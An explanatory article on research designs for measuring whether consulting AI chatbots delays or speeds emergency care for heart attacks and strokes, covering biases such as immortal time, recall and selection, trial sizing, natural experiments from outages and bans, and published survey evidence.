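Studies lose participants with each additional request for data. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers went back to 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories and asked for their records from a survey platform too. Only 425 remained in the linked sample. People who donate can also differ from those who refuse. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, donors had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more to them, while the most intensive users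 were less likely to donate. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it relies on assumptions about why people refuse. Patients who believed a chatbot and stayed at home may be too ashamed to donate, and their absence would make the chatbot look safer.

This design poses the greatest privacy risk of the three. About 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) contained explicit personal health information, and 8.57% of those named a particular hospital or doctor. According to the ethics statement in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), the life events in a history covering several years can identify a person even without a name. Adding the time of a hospital admission makes identification easier.

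A study of delay needs only the conversations between the first symptom and arrival, so patients could export just those. A program on their own device could remove names before the upload, as in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study. Researchers should state plainly in the consent form that they will link the chats to hospital records. Accepting a company's terms of use is no substitute. According to *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, only 0.05% of about 116 million search engine users clicked on the terms in a month.

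### When waiting leads to the chat

In the Danish stroke study, patients who first called their general practitioner reached the hospital after a median of 1,337 minutes, compared with 142 for those who first called an ambulance. Most of this gap arose before any doctor had given advice, because the first group waited a median of 975 minutes before calling, compared with 86 for the second.

The same thing can happen with chatbots, because a person who waits longer has more time to open one. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients wait 1 hour and half wait 6, whether or not they use a chatbot. While waiting, each opens a chatbot at a rate of 0.1 per hour. The chance of opening one within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−0.1*t*), which is 9.5% for those who wait 1 hour and 45.1% for those who wait 6.

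| | Wait 1 hour | Wait 6 hours | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a chatbot | 48 | 226 | 5.1 hours |
| Did not | 452 | 274 | 2.9 hours |

Chatbot users wait more than two hours longer on average than non-users, although the chatbot did not affect how long anyone waited. The delay led people to use the chatbot, so the comparison seems to show cause and effect in reverse.

Epidemiologists call the hours before the first message immortal time. Patients count as chatbot users only if they are still at home when they open the chatbot, which makes the chatbot appear to lengthen the delay before they arrive for care. In drug studies, the outcome is often death, and immortal time then biases the results in the drug's favor because patients have to survive until they get the drug to count as treated.

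The error can be large. In *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which the faulty method gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, a large apparent benefit. A corrected analysis of the same question gave 1.12, with a confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.28. They also cite a review of 200 observational drug studies, over 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned starting points.

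The first step in the remedy is to count people as users only from their first message, so that all the hours before it count as waiting without a chatbot. In the example, patients spend about 2,732 hours waiting without one, and 727 of them arrive without ever opening one, a rate of 0.27 arrivals per hour. They spend 768 hours waiting after opening one, and 273 arrive, a rate of 0.36 per hour. The chatbot now seems to speed up arrival by about a third, which is also wrong, because people who have been waiting for hours are both more likely to have opened a chatbot and closer to the six-hour mark, when everyone still waiting arrives.

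Rea, Morabito and colleagues (2024) simulated this second error in *The hazard of using the Poisson model*. With a true risk ratio of 0.75, the simple hourly rates gave 1.61 when the event became much more common over time and 0.22 when it became much less common. In real emergencies, people with obvious symptoms leave for care early and the rest may wait longer, so the arrival rate could well fall over time. The error would then make the chatbot seem to slow people down.

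Researchers therefore also have to compare people who had waited equally long. Just before one hour, 95 of the 1,000 patients have opened a chatbot and 905 have not. Half of each group then arrives. At six hours, everyone still waiting in both groups arrives. The comparison correctly shows no effect of the chatbot at either time. A Cox model, a standard method for analyzing times to an event, makes this comparison at every moment if researchers measure time from the onset and count each person as a non-user until they open a chatbot and as a user afterward.

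Matching also corrects this error, and the correction is easier to see. *A Design-Based Matching Framework for Staggered Adoption with Time-Varying Confounding* (2025) builds on risk-set matching, in which researchers pair each person who starts a treatment with a similar person who has not started yet. Someone who opens a chatbot after 30 minutes would be paired with someone who was also still waiting at 30 minutes. In the example, both have three more hours to wait on average. The partner must stay in the comparison even if he opens a chatbot later. If researchers chose only partners who never opened one, the partners' average remaining wait would fall to 2.4 hours, and a smaller version of the original error would return.

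Subtracting the time before the first message from each user's delay does not reliably remove the bias. It gives 2.8 hours for users and 2.9 for non-users, which looks right only by coincidence. If people opened chatbots at a rate of 0.3 per hour instead, the same subtraction would give 3.1 hours for users and 1.9 for non-users. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* also concludes, in general terms, that leaving out immortal time does not fully remove the bias.

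All of these corrections require a registry to record when symptoms began and when the patient first messaged the chatbot, not just whether the patient used one. Even then, two people who have waited equally long may not feel equally ill. Pain that suddenly gets worse can make someone both open a chatbot and leave for the hospital, so the chatbot will appear to shorten delay unless researchers also match patients on how their symptoms were changing.

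### Patients who never arrive

Hospital data leave out people who die at home or recover there without a diagnosis, which can hide harm. Suppose 100 people with heart attacks would all have arrived after three hours, but a chatbot reassures ten of them and they never go. The hospital sees 90 patients with an average delay of three hours, the same average as if all 100 had come.

It can also hide a benefit. If 80 people would have arrived after 3 hours and 20 would have stayed at home, a chatbot that got those 20 to hospital after 20 hours would raise the average delay among patients who arrived from 3 hours to 6.4, even though it delayed nobody and helped 20 more people get care.

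To look for hidden harm, researchers could ask the families of people who died at home whether anyone had consulted a chatbot. If chatbot use was more common among those who died than among similar patients who reached care, that would be a warning sign, though there would often be nobody to ask about people who lived alone. A hidden benefit might appear as an unusual number of chatbot users who arrive very late and say they had not planned to come at all.

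A more thorough solution is to enroll people before they fall ill and follow them through their hospital and death records, but this would require a very large study. If 0.5% of 10,000 adults had a heart attack or stroke in a year and one in ten of those asked a chatbot, the study would find five cases. Enrolling people with known heart disease would produce far more. At the rate in the trial by Dracup and colleagues, about 1,600 of 10,000 such people would come to the hospital with a suspected heart attack within two years, and perhaps 160 of them would have asked a chatbot.

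Interview studies also miss some patients who do reach the hospital. In the Danish sample, 46% had arrived within three hours of onset, compared with 40% in the national stroke registry. Comparing a sample with a registry shows whether the sample overrepresents early arrivals, but not whether the missing patients had used chatbots.

### What patients remember

Patients who arrive late may search their memories for a reason and recall a chat that faster patients have forgotten. Suppose 100 patients waited 1 hour and 100 waited 6, and 20 in each group used a chatbot. If all 20 users who waited 6 hours remember the chat but only 10 of those who waited 1 hour do, the average delay will seem to be 4.3 hours for users and 3.4 for non-users. This gap of almost an hour comes entirely from forgetting, but it makes the chatbot look harmful.

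Patients may also misreport the advice. A person who ended up with heart damage may recall a balanced answer as reassuring, which would make the advice seem more harmful than it was. Another may leave out a clear warning because they are embarrassed to have ignored it. Researchers could detect both errors by comparing patients' accounts with saved chats, at least among patients willing to share their chats. They could also compare interviews done before the diagnosis with those done after. If reports of bad advice become more common once patients know they had a heart attack, hindsight is the likely reason.

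The longer people wait to seek care, the less accurately they remember when their symptoms began. For this reason, *Association of Time of Day With Functional Outcome in Intracerebral Hemorrhage* excluded patients admitted more than nine hours after onset. A chatbot study that did the same would exclude people whom bad advice had kept at home overnight. It would do better to keep them and report how uncertain their onset times are. Hellström Ängerud and colleagues note that painkillers and sedatives may also have affected what their heart attack patients recalled, even within 24 hours of admission.

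### Who chooses to ask

People who ask a chatbot may seek care early or late for other reasons. In the interviews reported in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, participants turned to AI when symptoms worried them but didn't seem clearly serious, often at night or when they were alone. Others used it because care was far away, slow or hard to fit around work. Any of these circumstances could lengthen the delay even without a chatbot.

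| What may differ | Likely effect on the comparison | How it would show in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: people who fear the bill ask a free chatbot and also put off care | Chatbot looks harmful | The gap between users and non-users shrinks among people whose emergency care is free |
| Access: people far from care ask a chatbot first | Chatbot looks harmful | Users also take longer between the call and arrival |
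| Age: users are younger, and some studies find that older patients wait longer | Chatbot looks helpful | The apparent benefit shrinks among people of the same age |
| Symptom ambiguity: vague symptoms prompt both questions and waiting | Chatbot looks harmful | The gap shrinks among people with similar symptoms when the chat began |

The time between the call and arrival is a useful check because a chat that ended before the call can do little to change how long the drive takes. If chatbot users also take longer over this interval, they probably live farther away. The check is imperfect because a chatbot can persuade someone to wait for an ambulance instead of driving, so researchers should compare people who traveled the same way.

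Symptom ambiguity is harder to deal with. If a gap appears only among patients with vague symptoms, those symptoms could be causing both the chat and the delay, or chatbots could be giving their worst advice about them. The patient's first message can help because it describes the symptoms before the chatbot has influenced him. Researchers should adjust for that description, not for how urgent the problem seemed to him later. If the chatbot works by changing how seriously people take their symptoms, adjusting for their later view removes part of the effect being measured.

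These problems combine in the German survey. Patients who had looked for advice online had less than half the odds of arriving by ambulance (odds ratio 0.46), after adjustment for age, education, complaint and several other factors. Online advice may have discouraged some people from calling one. But the model also adjusted for how urgent patients felt their problem was when they filled in the survey, which the advice could have changed. The shortest category for how long symptoms had lasted was "since today," so it grouped people who called an ambulance within ten minutes with people who had been searching for ten hours.

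## Measuring delay by experiment

Random assignment would remove most of the differences between people who ask a chatbot and people who don't. The simplest trial would take people who describe chest pain to a chatbot and randomly choose which of them see advice to call an ambulance. This trial would be unethical because some of the people who didn't see the advice would lose heart muscle, and a few would probably die. Researchers may assign people at random only while experts are unsure which group will do better, a condition ethicists call equipoise. Doctors already give this advice, and no cardiologist doubts that someone who may be having a heart attack should get help.

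Experts are unsure whether access to a chatbot gets people to care sooner, because it can falsely reassure them as well as warn them. Researchers can therefore offer one to randomly chosen people, provided that everyone remains free to call for help and seek advice elsewhere. They can also compare two versions of an urgent message, stagger a launch across regions, or study the hours when a chatbot was down.

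Companies face a milder form of the same problem. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives the example of measuring a call center's value when the firm can't block customers from calling. The firm may use a natural experiment, in which outside events or people's own choices, not the researchers, determine who gets the service. But if it only compares callers with customers who never called, the problem of self-selection returns.

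### Offering a chatbot at random

An encouragement trial offers a tool to randomly chosen people, who may or may not use it. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a large one that ran for a month from June 2, 2025, at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. When a patient booked an outpatient appointment online, the booking system decided at random whether to send a link to a medical chatbot, along with a message from the hospital encouraging the patient to use it before the visit. The main comparison covered 11,666 visits. The researchers matched the chatbot's logs to hospital records, so they didn't have to ask patients whether they had used it.

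Patients used the chatbot before 998 (17.1%) of the 5,828 visits for which they had the link. The chatbot usually warned them about the risks of medicines but freely recommended diagnostic tests, and this seems to have affected the care they received. Doctors prescribed medicine at about 87% of all visits. When patients had the link, the prescription rate was 4.6 percentage points lower and the rate of ordering tests was 2.7 points higher.

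The 4.6 points is the difference between all patients who got the link and all who didn't, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. As *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* explains, this figure understates the effect of using a treatment when some people don't take it up. Imagine 1,000 visits by patients with the link. Doctors prescribe medicine at 46 fewer of these visits than they otherwise would have, and patients used the chatbot before 171 of them. If the link made no difference at the other 829 visits, all 46 must be among the 171, which is 27%:

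effect among users = difference in outcome ÷ difference in use = 4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 points

This step works only if the offer affects the outcome solely through use of the chatbot, a condition called the exclusion restriction. *Developing a Digital Marketplace for Family Planning*, a pilot trial of a digital health service, notes that this condition has no direct test. In Sichuan, the hospital's message might have led some patients to read about their illness elsewhere. If that alone had lowered prescribing by one point, the effect among users would be 3.6 ÷ 0.171, or 21 points instead of 27. Dividing by such a low take-up multiplies any such error, and any chance error, by nearly six.

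The offer must also increase use, as it clearly did here. *What are the statistical implications of treatment non‐compliance in cluster randomized trials* lists two further conditions: the offer must not deter anyone who would otherwise have used the tool, and what happens in one group must not affect the other. The first was easy to meet in Sichuan, because patients without the link couldn't open the chatbot.

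To check whether doctors had changed how they treated everyone, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned a third of the doctors to see no patients with the link. Patients without the link received similar care from both sets of doctors, so there was no sign of such a change. In a trial of how long people delay care at home, a wife with the chatbot could ask it about her husband, who might be in the other group. Assigning whole households to the same group would prevent that.

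The 27-point figure also applies only to people who use the chatbot when they get the link. In Sichuan, these people were more likely to be young, male, employed and new to the hospital. A delay trial with similar take-up would reveal little about how a chatbot affects older patients who would never open it.

The Sichuan trial did not measure prehospital delay. Patients had booked their appointments about 25 hours ahead on average, so they had decided to seek care before they could open the chatbot. The trial also excluded people who walked in without an online appointment, who made up about a third of outpatient visits. Patients missed 6.6% of appointments, and the rate was similar with and without the chatbot link. The chatbot therefore doesn't seem to have kept people away from care they had already arranged, but the trial doesn't show how it would affect someone at home with chest pain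 who hasn't yet arranged care.

The trial also gives a good reason to measure arrivals rather than intentions. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with the link said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. But according to hospital records, the groups bought their prescribed medicines and completed their tests at similar rates. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, so part of the gap in intentions may be due to who chose to respond.

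### How large a delay trial has to be

Suppose that using a chatbot cuts delay by a third, for example from three hours to two. Because a few patients wait far longer than most, researchers would usually compare the logarithm of delay, which turns this proportional cut into a fixed difference of ln(2/3), or −0.405. Suppose also that log delay follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the median delay is three hours, about two-thirds of patients arrive between 40 minutes and 13.4 hours after their symptoms begin.

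If everyone in one group uses the chatbot and nobody in the other does, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting this difference, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, needs the following number of emergencies in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² ÷ 0.405² ≈ 215

If only 17% of the people offered the chatbot use it during an emergency, the average difference between the groups shrinks to 17% of 0.405, which is about a 7% cut in delay. The experiment then needs almost 35 times as many emergencies, or about 7,430 per group, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference.

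Most participants will not have an emergency during the trial. The table uses the same rates as the earlier enrollment estimates: 0.5% of adults have a heart attack or stroke in a year, and about 16% of people with known heart disease have a suspected heart attack within two years.

| Difference in use between groups | Emergencies needed per group | Adults to enroll in total, followed for one year | Heart patients to enroll in total, followed for two years |
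|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 215 | 86,000 | 2,700 |
| 50 points | 860 | 344,000 | 10,750 |
| 17 points | 7,430 | 3 million | 93,000 |
| 5 points | 85,900 | 34 million | 1.1 million |

A trial in the general population therefore looks impractical unless a health service or a very large company runs it. A trial among heart patients is feasible if many of them use the chatbot. Dracup and colleagues recorded 565 emergencies, which would be enough if chatbot use differed between the trial groups by about 87 percentage points.

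The trial's size depends on the difference in chatbot use between the groups, because some people who aren't offered a chatbot will use one anyway. If 40% of the offered group and 15% of the other group use one during an emergency, the difference is 25 percentage points and the trial needs about 3,440 emergencies per group. The 17% from Sichuan is also an unreliable guide to chatbot use in emergencies. Those patients had about a day to open the link. Someone with chest pain has only minutes but may have a stronger reason to ask.

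The assumed effect is also optimistic. In the more successful education programs, the median reduction was 40 minutes. If users saved 40 minutes out of three hours, a trial would need about 560 emergencies per group at full take-up and 19,350 at 17% take-up. If the standard deviation of log delay were 2, which is plausible given the long tail of delays in northern Sweden, every figure in the table would rise by 78%.

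Researchers could get more heart patients to use the chatbot by installing it on their phones and having them practice with it. But a practice session about chest pain also teaches patients about the symptom, so they might seek care sooner even if they don't use the chatbot when the pain starts. The control group should therefore get the same lesson and rehearse a plan that doesn't involve a chatbot.

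### Comparing two versions of an urgent message

A company that already has millions of users can skip the offer and randomly vary what its chatbot tells people who may be having an emergency. Both versions would have to clearly tell the person to call an ambulance now. One version could also tell users not to worry about a false alarm, or ask them to involve someone else in the house, to test whether either addition shortens delay. Such a trial is ethical as long as nobody knows which wording works better.

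Everyone in the trial has already opened the chatbot, so take-up is no longer a problem. Each user's remaining delay is measured from the message, and the log records exactly when that was sent. The computer should assign the version only after the chatbot has flagged that the user needs urgent advice. If the versions also asked different questions beforehand, they could give urgent advice to different kinds of people, and comparing only those who received it would be unfair.

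The choice between two sound messages probably affects delay much less than having a chatbot at all. If one version cut the remaining delay by 10% compared with the other, and that delay varied as much as in the earlier calculation, the trial would need about 3,180 emergencies per version. If one in ten people who see an urgent message has a real emergency, about 31,800 people would need to see each version.

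Finding out what those users did next is hard. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google randomly assigned 5,960 adults to one of three chatbots that helped people prepare for a doctor's visit. The chatbots used the same language model and differed only in their hidden instructions. Only 1,656 people started, and the team analyzed 866 conversations with 802 of them. A follow-up survey two weeks later received answers about 95 of these conversations.

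At that 11% response rate, the trial of two urgent messages would need about 289,000 users per version instead of 31,800. Even then, users who had died could not answer, and those still in hospital would be unlikely to. It would be far better to ask users in advance for permission to check hospital, ambulance and death records.

Tan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between clinicians' and patients' ratings of the conversations. A message that doctors or users rate highly may therefore not bring people to hospital sooner.

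Most participants in Google's Fitbit trial never reported a diagnosis, and Breda and colleagues could not control when people described their symptoms. Some may have described them before the telling signs appeared, and others after years of illness. A trial of delay would have to ask participants when their symptoms began and check that the groups given each version of the AI had waited about equally long.

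The main limitation is that comparing two messages can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. Both groups could arrive later than they would have without a chatbot.

### Staggered rollouts

A health service that plans to give everyone a chatbot usually has to do so in stages. If it chooses at random which regions go first, the rollout becomes an experiment at little extra cost. REACT, which randomized American cities, is a precedent. Companies more often choose the order themselves, for legal or commercial reasons, and researchers have to work with that order.

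*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used a staggered rollout. The petition website Change.org gave an AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. The researchers compared how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same weeks, a method called difference-in-differences. They studied the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it.

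Suppose the share of heart attack patients who arrive within three hours rises from 40% to 45% in the region that gets a chatbot first, and from 42% to 44% in the region that is still waiting. The estimated effect is 5 minus 2, or 3 percentage points. This is right only if both regions would have changed equally without the chatbot. Researchers can check whether the regions followed the same trend before the launch, but not whether they would have continued to. A new ambulance station or a bad flu season in one region would bias the estimate. Randomizing the order in which regions get the chatbot protects against this when there are many regions, but the eight areas in the Heart Matters trial were too few.

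A rollout also has a dilution problem similar to that of an encouragement trial, and usually worse. If 5% of patients use the new chatbot and it cuts their delay by a third, the average patient's delay falls by only 2%, or less than four minutes out of three hours. Detecting that takes about 85,900 emergencies per group, before allowing for ordinary fluctuations in each region.

People in the waiting region may also use another chatbot. When ChatGPT's health feature reached American users in July 2026, people everywhere could already ask ordinary chatbots about their health, so a comparison with another country would test the effect of the feature, not of having access to a chatbot.

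### Outages, bans and launches

Outages make a chatbot unavailable for reasons unrelated to anyone's symptoms, so researchers can study the effect of losing access without having to withhold it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used outages to show that investors trade less when ChatGPT is down. The eight outages they studied lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, and trading volume fell by about 10%, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. The team also checked news reports to make sure no other services had failed at the same times.

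Emergencies are much rarer than trades. Suppose that 200 heart attacks and strokes begin in a large country every hour, that 5% of these patients would ask a chatbot, and that asking cuts delay by a third. A complete two-hour outage would affect only about 20 of the 400 patients. Researchers would need more than 100 such outages to detect the effect, even with unlimited data from hours without an outage.

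Real outages are also seldom complete. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had problems at overlapping times. OpenAI's first fault kept some users out for 34 minutes, and some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. When only one fails, users can switch to another.

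An outage may also cause delay. A woman who spends 20 minutes trying to log in before she calls an ambulance reaches the hospital later than if she had never thought of asking a chatbot. The comparison would then make chatbots look more helpful than they are. It could also mislead if the same network fault disrupted emergency calls or hospital computers, so researchers would have to check for that.

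Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in Austria, France and Spain. Other AI tools remained available during the ban, and the study found tentative evidence that Italians quickly turned to virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

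In the large country imagined above, a four-week ban would cover about 134,000 emergencies, more than the 85,900 needed. But if half of the would-be users got around the ban, the number needed would quadruple to about 344,000.

*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of Italian programmers, estimated the effects of the ban and of its end separately. A study of delay could do the same to check its findings. If losing the chatbot made patients slower to seek urgent care, getting it back should make them faster again. A change with some other cause would be unlikely to reverse when the ban ended.

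When a chatbot launches everywhere at once, there is no region without it to use for comparison. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) instead compared words that ChatGPT favors with words it uses about as often as people do. This method assumes that the release did not affect the second group, which is doubtful if ChatGPT changes language as a whole.

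A study could compare delay for heart attacks with delay for emergencies in which hardly anyone consults a chatbot, such as serious road injuries. This would help account for changes in the ambulance service, which would affect both. But people rarely wait at home with a serious road injury, so a heart attack awareness campaign or a new fee for emergency care could change delay for heart attacks alone, and researchers could mistake that change for an effect of chatbots.

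### What to count

Even a randomized trial can miss both harm and benefit if it includes only people who reach a hospital. Researchers should therefore use hospital, ambulance and death records to follow everyone they assign, and report results per 10,000 people assigned.

| Outcome | What to count in each group | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival within a treatment window | People with a confirmed emergency who arrive in time for treatment, such as within three hours | Whether patients gain time when it matters most |
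| The long tail | People with a confirmed emergency who arrive after more than 12 hours, or never | Harm from false reassurance, which a median can hide |
| Unnecessary visits | Emergency department visits that end without an urgent diagnosis | The cost of false alarms |
| Deaths | Deaths from any cause, at home as well as in hospital | Harm among people who never reach care |

Counting arrivals within a window takes more patients than comparing log delay, because it discards how early or late each person came. If the median delay is four hours, cutting every delay by a third would raise the share who arrive within three hours from 42% to 53%. At full take-up, detecting that increase takes about 340 emergencies per group, compared with 215 for log delay. At 17% take-up, it takes about 11,600. The extra patients may be worth it, since treatment depends on whether someone arrives in time. A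 difference in shares, unlike a difference in medians, can also safely be divided by the difference in use.

Unnecessary visits can outweigh a gain in speed. Among 10,000 adults followed for a year, about 50 would have a heart attack or stroke. If 17% of those 50 used the chatbot, and using it raised their chance of arriving in time by 11 percentage points, about one more person would arrive in time. If the chatbot also led one in every 100 adults to make an unnecessary trip, a rate invented for illustration, there would be 100 unnecessary trips for each additional person who arrived in time. A trial that measured only delay would not count those trips.

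Researchers should determine when symptoms began in the same way in both groups. If they use chat logs for users and memory for everyone else, the method alone could create a difference in measured delay. Interviewers should ask everyone the same questions, without knowing who got the offer.

### Supervision and stopping rules

Before a large trial, researchers can test a chatbot on a small number of real patients while doctors watch. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, did this with AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google. At a primary care clinic in Boston, 100 patients with urgent but not emergency complaints talked to AMIE up to five days before an appointment. A doctor followed each chat live through a shared screen and had to step in if any of four things happened:

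- someone seemed in immediate danger of harming themselves or others
- the chat was causing the patient serious distress
- the doctor saw a risk of medical harm
- the patient asked to stop

The team paused recruitment after the first ten patients to review all the data. The doctors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, but in two cases they raised the possibility of an emergency with the patient. In one, the doctor asked about symptoms and ruled out an urgent condition, and in the other, the doctor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.

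Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Clinic staff had screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and none of the patients turned out to need it. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to send real patients to emergency care has not been studied. The study had no comparison group, so it could not have measured an effect on delay.

Google has since moved on to a randomized trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) says the trial will compare AI with standard practice in online care, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing. Patients in online care have already contacted a provider, so this trial is also unlikely to show how long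 people wait before doing so.

Live supervision would be hard to copy in a delay trial because researchers can't predict when a participant will have an emergency. A doctor who steps in also changes the delay that researchers are trying to measure. A workable compromise is to have software flag any chat that mentions a danger sign but doesn't lead to urgent advice, and have a clinician contact that person at once. The analysis should keep these people in their assigned groups. The results would then apply to a chatbot with this safeguard and would probably understate the harm from one without it.

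The stopping rules should be in writing before the trial begins, and an independent committee should apply them. The trial could pause after a small number of confirmed emergencies, as the AMIE study did after ten patients. It should also pause whenever the chatbot tells someone with an emergency to wait, and stay paused until the committee knows whether the same fault could affect others.

The committee should need less evidence to stop the trial for harm than for benefit. It also has to allow for repeated looks at the data. If a chatbot made no difference and the committee tested for a difference five times, each time at the 5% level, it would have about a 14% chance of a false alarm. A stricter threshold at the early looks solves this problem for benefit, but for harm it may be wiser to accept some false alarms.

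Tracking deaths alone would reveal harm too late. If 10% of patients with an emergency normally die and a chatbot raised this to 12%, a trial would need about 3,840 emergencies per group to detect the increase, even if everyone offered the chatbot used it. A trial with 215 emergencies per group would probably miss it. The committee should also track how many people with an emergency are still at home 12 hours after a chat, since that number would rise sooner.

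The chatbot may change during the trial. Halfway through the AMIE study, the team switched to a faster version of the underlying model because replies had become slow. A company could update its chatbot many times during a delay trial, which might take years. Researchers should record which version each person used, and the committee should review the chatbot's emergency advice again after every major update.

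## What evidence from real users shows so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have both asked emergency patients whether they had consulted a chatbot and recorded when their symptoms began. Such a study is harder to rule out for appendicitis or sepsis than for heart attacks, strokes or children's emergencies, but none is well known. The larger data sets on real users don't measure delay in seeking care, because Symptomate's users reported only what they planned to do and the patients in the Sichuan trial had already booked their care.

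Two case reports, each about one man, come closest to measuring delay. Surveys include thousands of people, but they cover skipped doctor's visits rather than delays in seeking urgent care. Interview and diary studies describe how people use chatbots when making decisions about care, but they don't measure how long anyone took to get to hospital.

### Near misses in emergency departments

In *When Patients Go to "Dr. Google" Before They Go to the Emergency Department*, Grasso, Rogalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 214 adults at a Baltimore hospital after triage. They asked patients whether and where they had searched online before coming, but did not ask specifically about chatbots or when the symptoms had begun. Answers to those two questions could have allowed a comparison of delay between chatbot users and other patients.

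Of the 214 patients, 62 (29%) had searched, nearly all with a search engine. Doctors ordered laboratory tests for 52% of the searchers, compared with 66% of the others, and admitted 19%, compared with 28%. More of the searchers also left before their care was complete (27% compared with 16%). None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in early departures would still be worth checking in a study of chatbots, because a patient who leaves early is recorded as having a short prehospital delay but may go untreated for days.

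Grasso and colleagues suspect that online reading gave patients unrealistic expectations. A simpler explanation is that the searchers were less ill. Their median age was 37, compared with 46 for non-searchers, and they had fewer chronic conditions. The team says it accounted for such differences, but the figures it reports are plain comparisons of the two groups. Only 37% of the patients approached took part. Even if the team had recorded when symptoms began, a simple comparison of delays would also have been biased, because people who wait longer have more time to search.

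Other studies have measured delay times. *Latent profile analysis of emergency department presentation characteristics*, a study of stroke patients, recorded the minutes from onset to recognizing the symptoms and from recognition to deciding to seek care, as well as whether patients lived alone and whether they came by ambulance. Studies like this could easily add a question about chatbots. In Germany, Oslislo and colleagues asked emergency patients only whether they would be willing to use a digital self-assessment tool.

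### Visits that people say they skipped

The most quoted figure on chatbots and care-seeking comes from a survey of more than 5,500 American adults that Gallup ran with the nonprofit West Health between October 27 and December 22, 2025. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of information or advice from AI. Raynes and Maese estimate that this represents 14 million adults.

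The projection of 14 million seems too high. According to the same article, 25% of Americans, or about 66 million adults, have used AI for health information, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. Fourteen million is 14% of 100 million people, or about 38% of adults.

West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reports that 2,407 people answered the question, about 44% of the sample before weighting, which probably explains the difference between the 14 million and 9 million estimates. Gallup therefore seems to have counted many more people as recent users than the 25% in its headline. One possible reason is that 55% of users named AI built into web search, such as the summaries Google shows above its results. People who read those summaries may not say they have "used AI" until a survey lists them as an example. If so, 14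 million is the right projection for the people who were asked the question, and 9 million comes from multiplying percentages with different bases.

Both numbers count skipped visits, and hardly any of these can have been emergencies. At the rate used in the earlier enrollment estimates, about 110,000 American adults have a heart attack or stroke in any 30 days. Even if all of them had skipped a visit on a chatbot's advice, they would make up less than 1% of the 14 million. Removing them would lower the 14% by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is far less than the survey's sampling error, so the result would look the same whether chatbots delayed all of these patients or none.

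The question can also misclassify who delayed care. It asks whether respondents "did not go see a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen." A man who waits six hours with chest pain on a chatbot's advice would answer no if he eventually saw a provider, and would be missing from the survey if he died at home. Another man who cancels tomorrow's appointment with his family doctor to call an ambulance tonight, also on a chatbot's advice, could reasonably answer yes.

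Gallup had the advantage of asking about visits people would otherwise have made. But respondents have to guess what they would have done, and some who credit AI for a skipped visit may not have been able to afford it anyway. Among users in households earning under $24,000 a year, 32% had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

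In the same survey, 22% said AI had helped them identify issues earlier. Comparing this with the 14% doesn't show that AI speeds up care more often than it prevents it. People who notice a problem earlier don't necessarily get care earlier, the "issue" could be a vitamin deficiency, and one person could belong to both groups. Skipping a visit is also not always harmful, since 19% said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures.

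KFF, an American health policy research organization, reported a larger figure from a survey of 1,343 adults conducted from February 24 to March 2, 2026. Among those who had asked a chatbot about their physical health in the past year, 42% did not follow up with a doctor or other professional (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Among those who had asked about their mental health, 58% did not. The 42% is based on roughly 390 people, so its margin of error is at least five points.

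KFF's figure is three times Gallup's mainly because its question is much broader. Anyone who asked about a cold, a diet or a test result that a doctor had already explained would count as not following up, though most of them probably would not have seen a doctor anyway. The mental health finding is more worrying because some of those users may have been in a crisis, but the survey did not separate them from people who wanted help sleeping.

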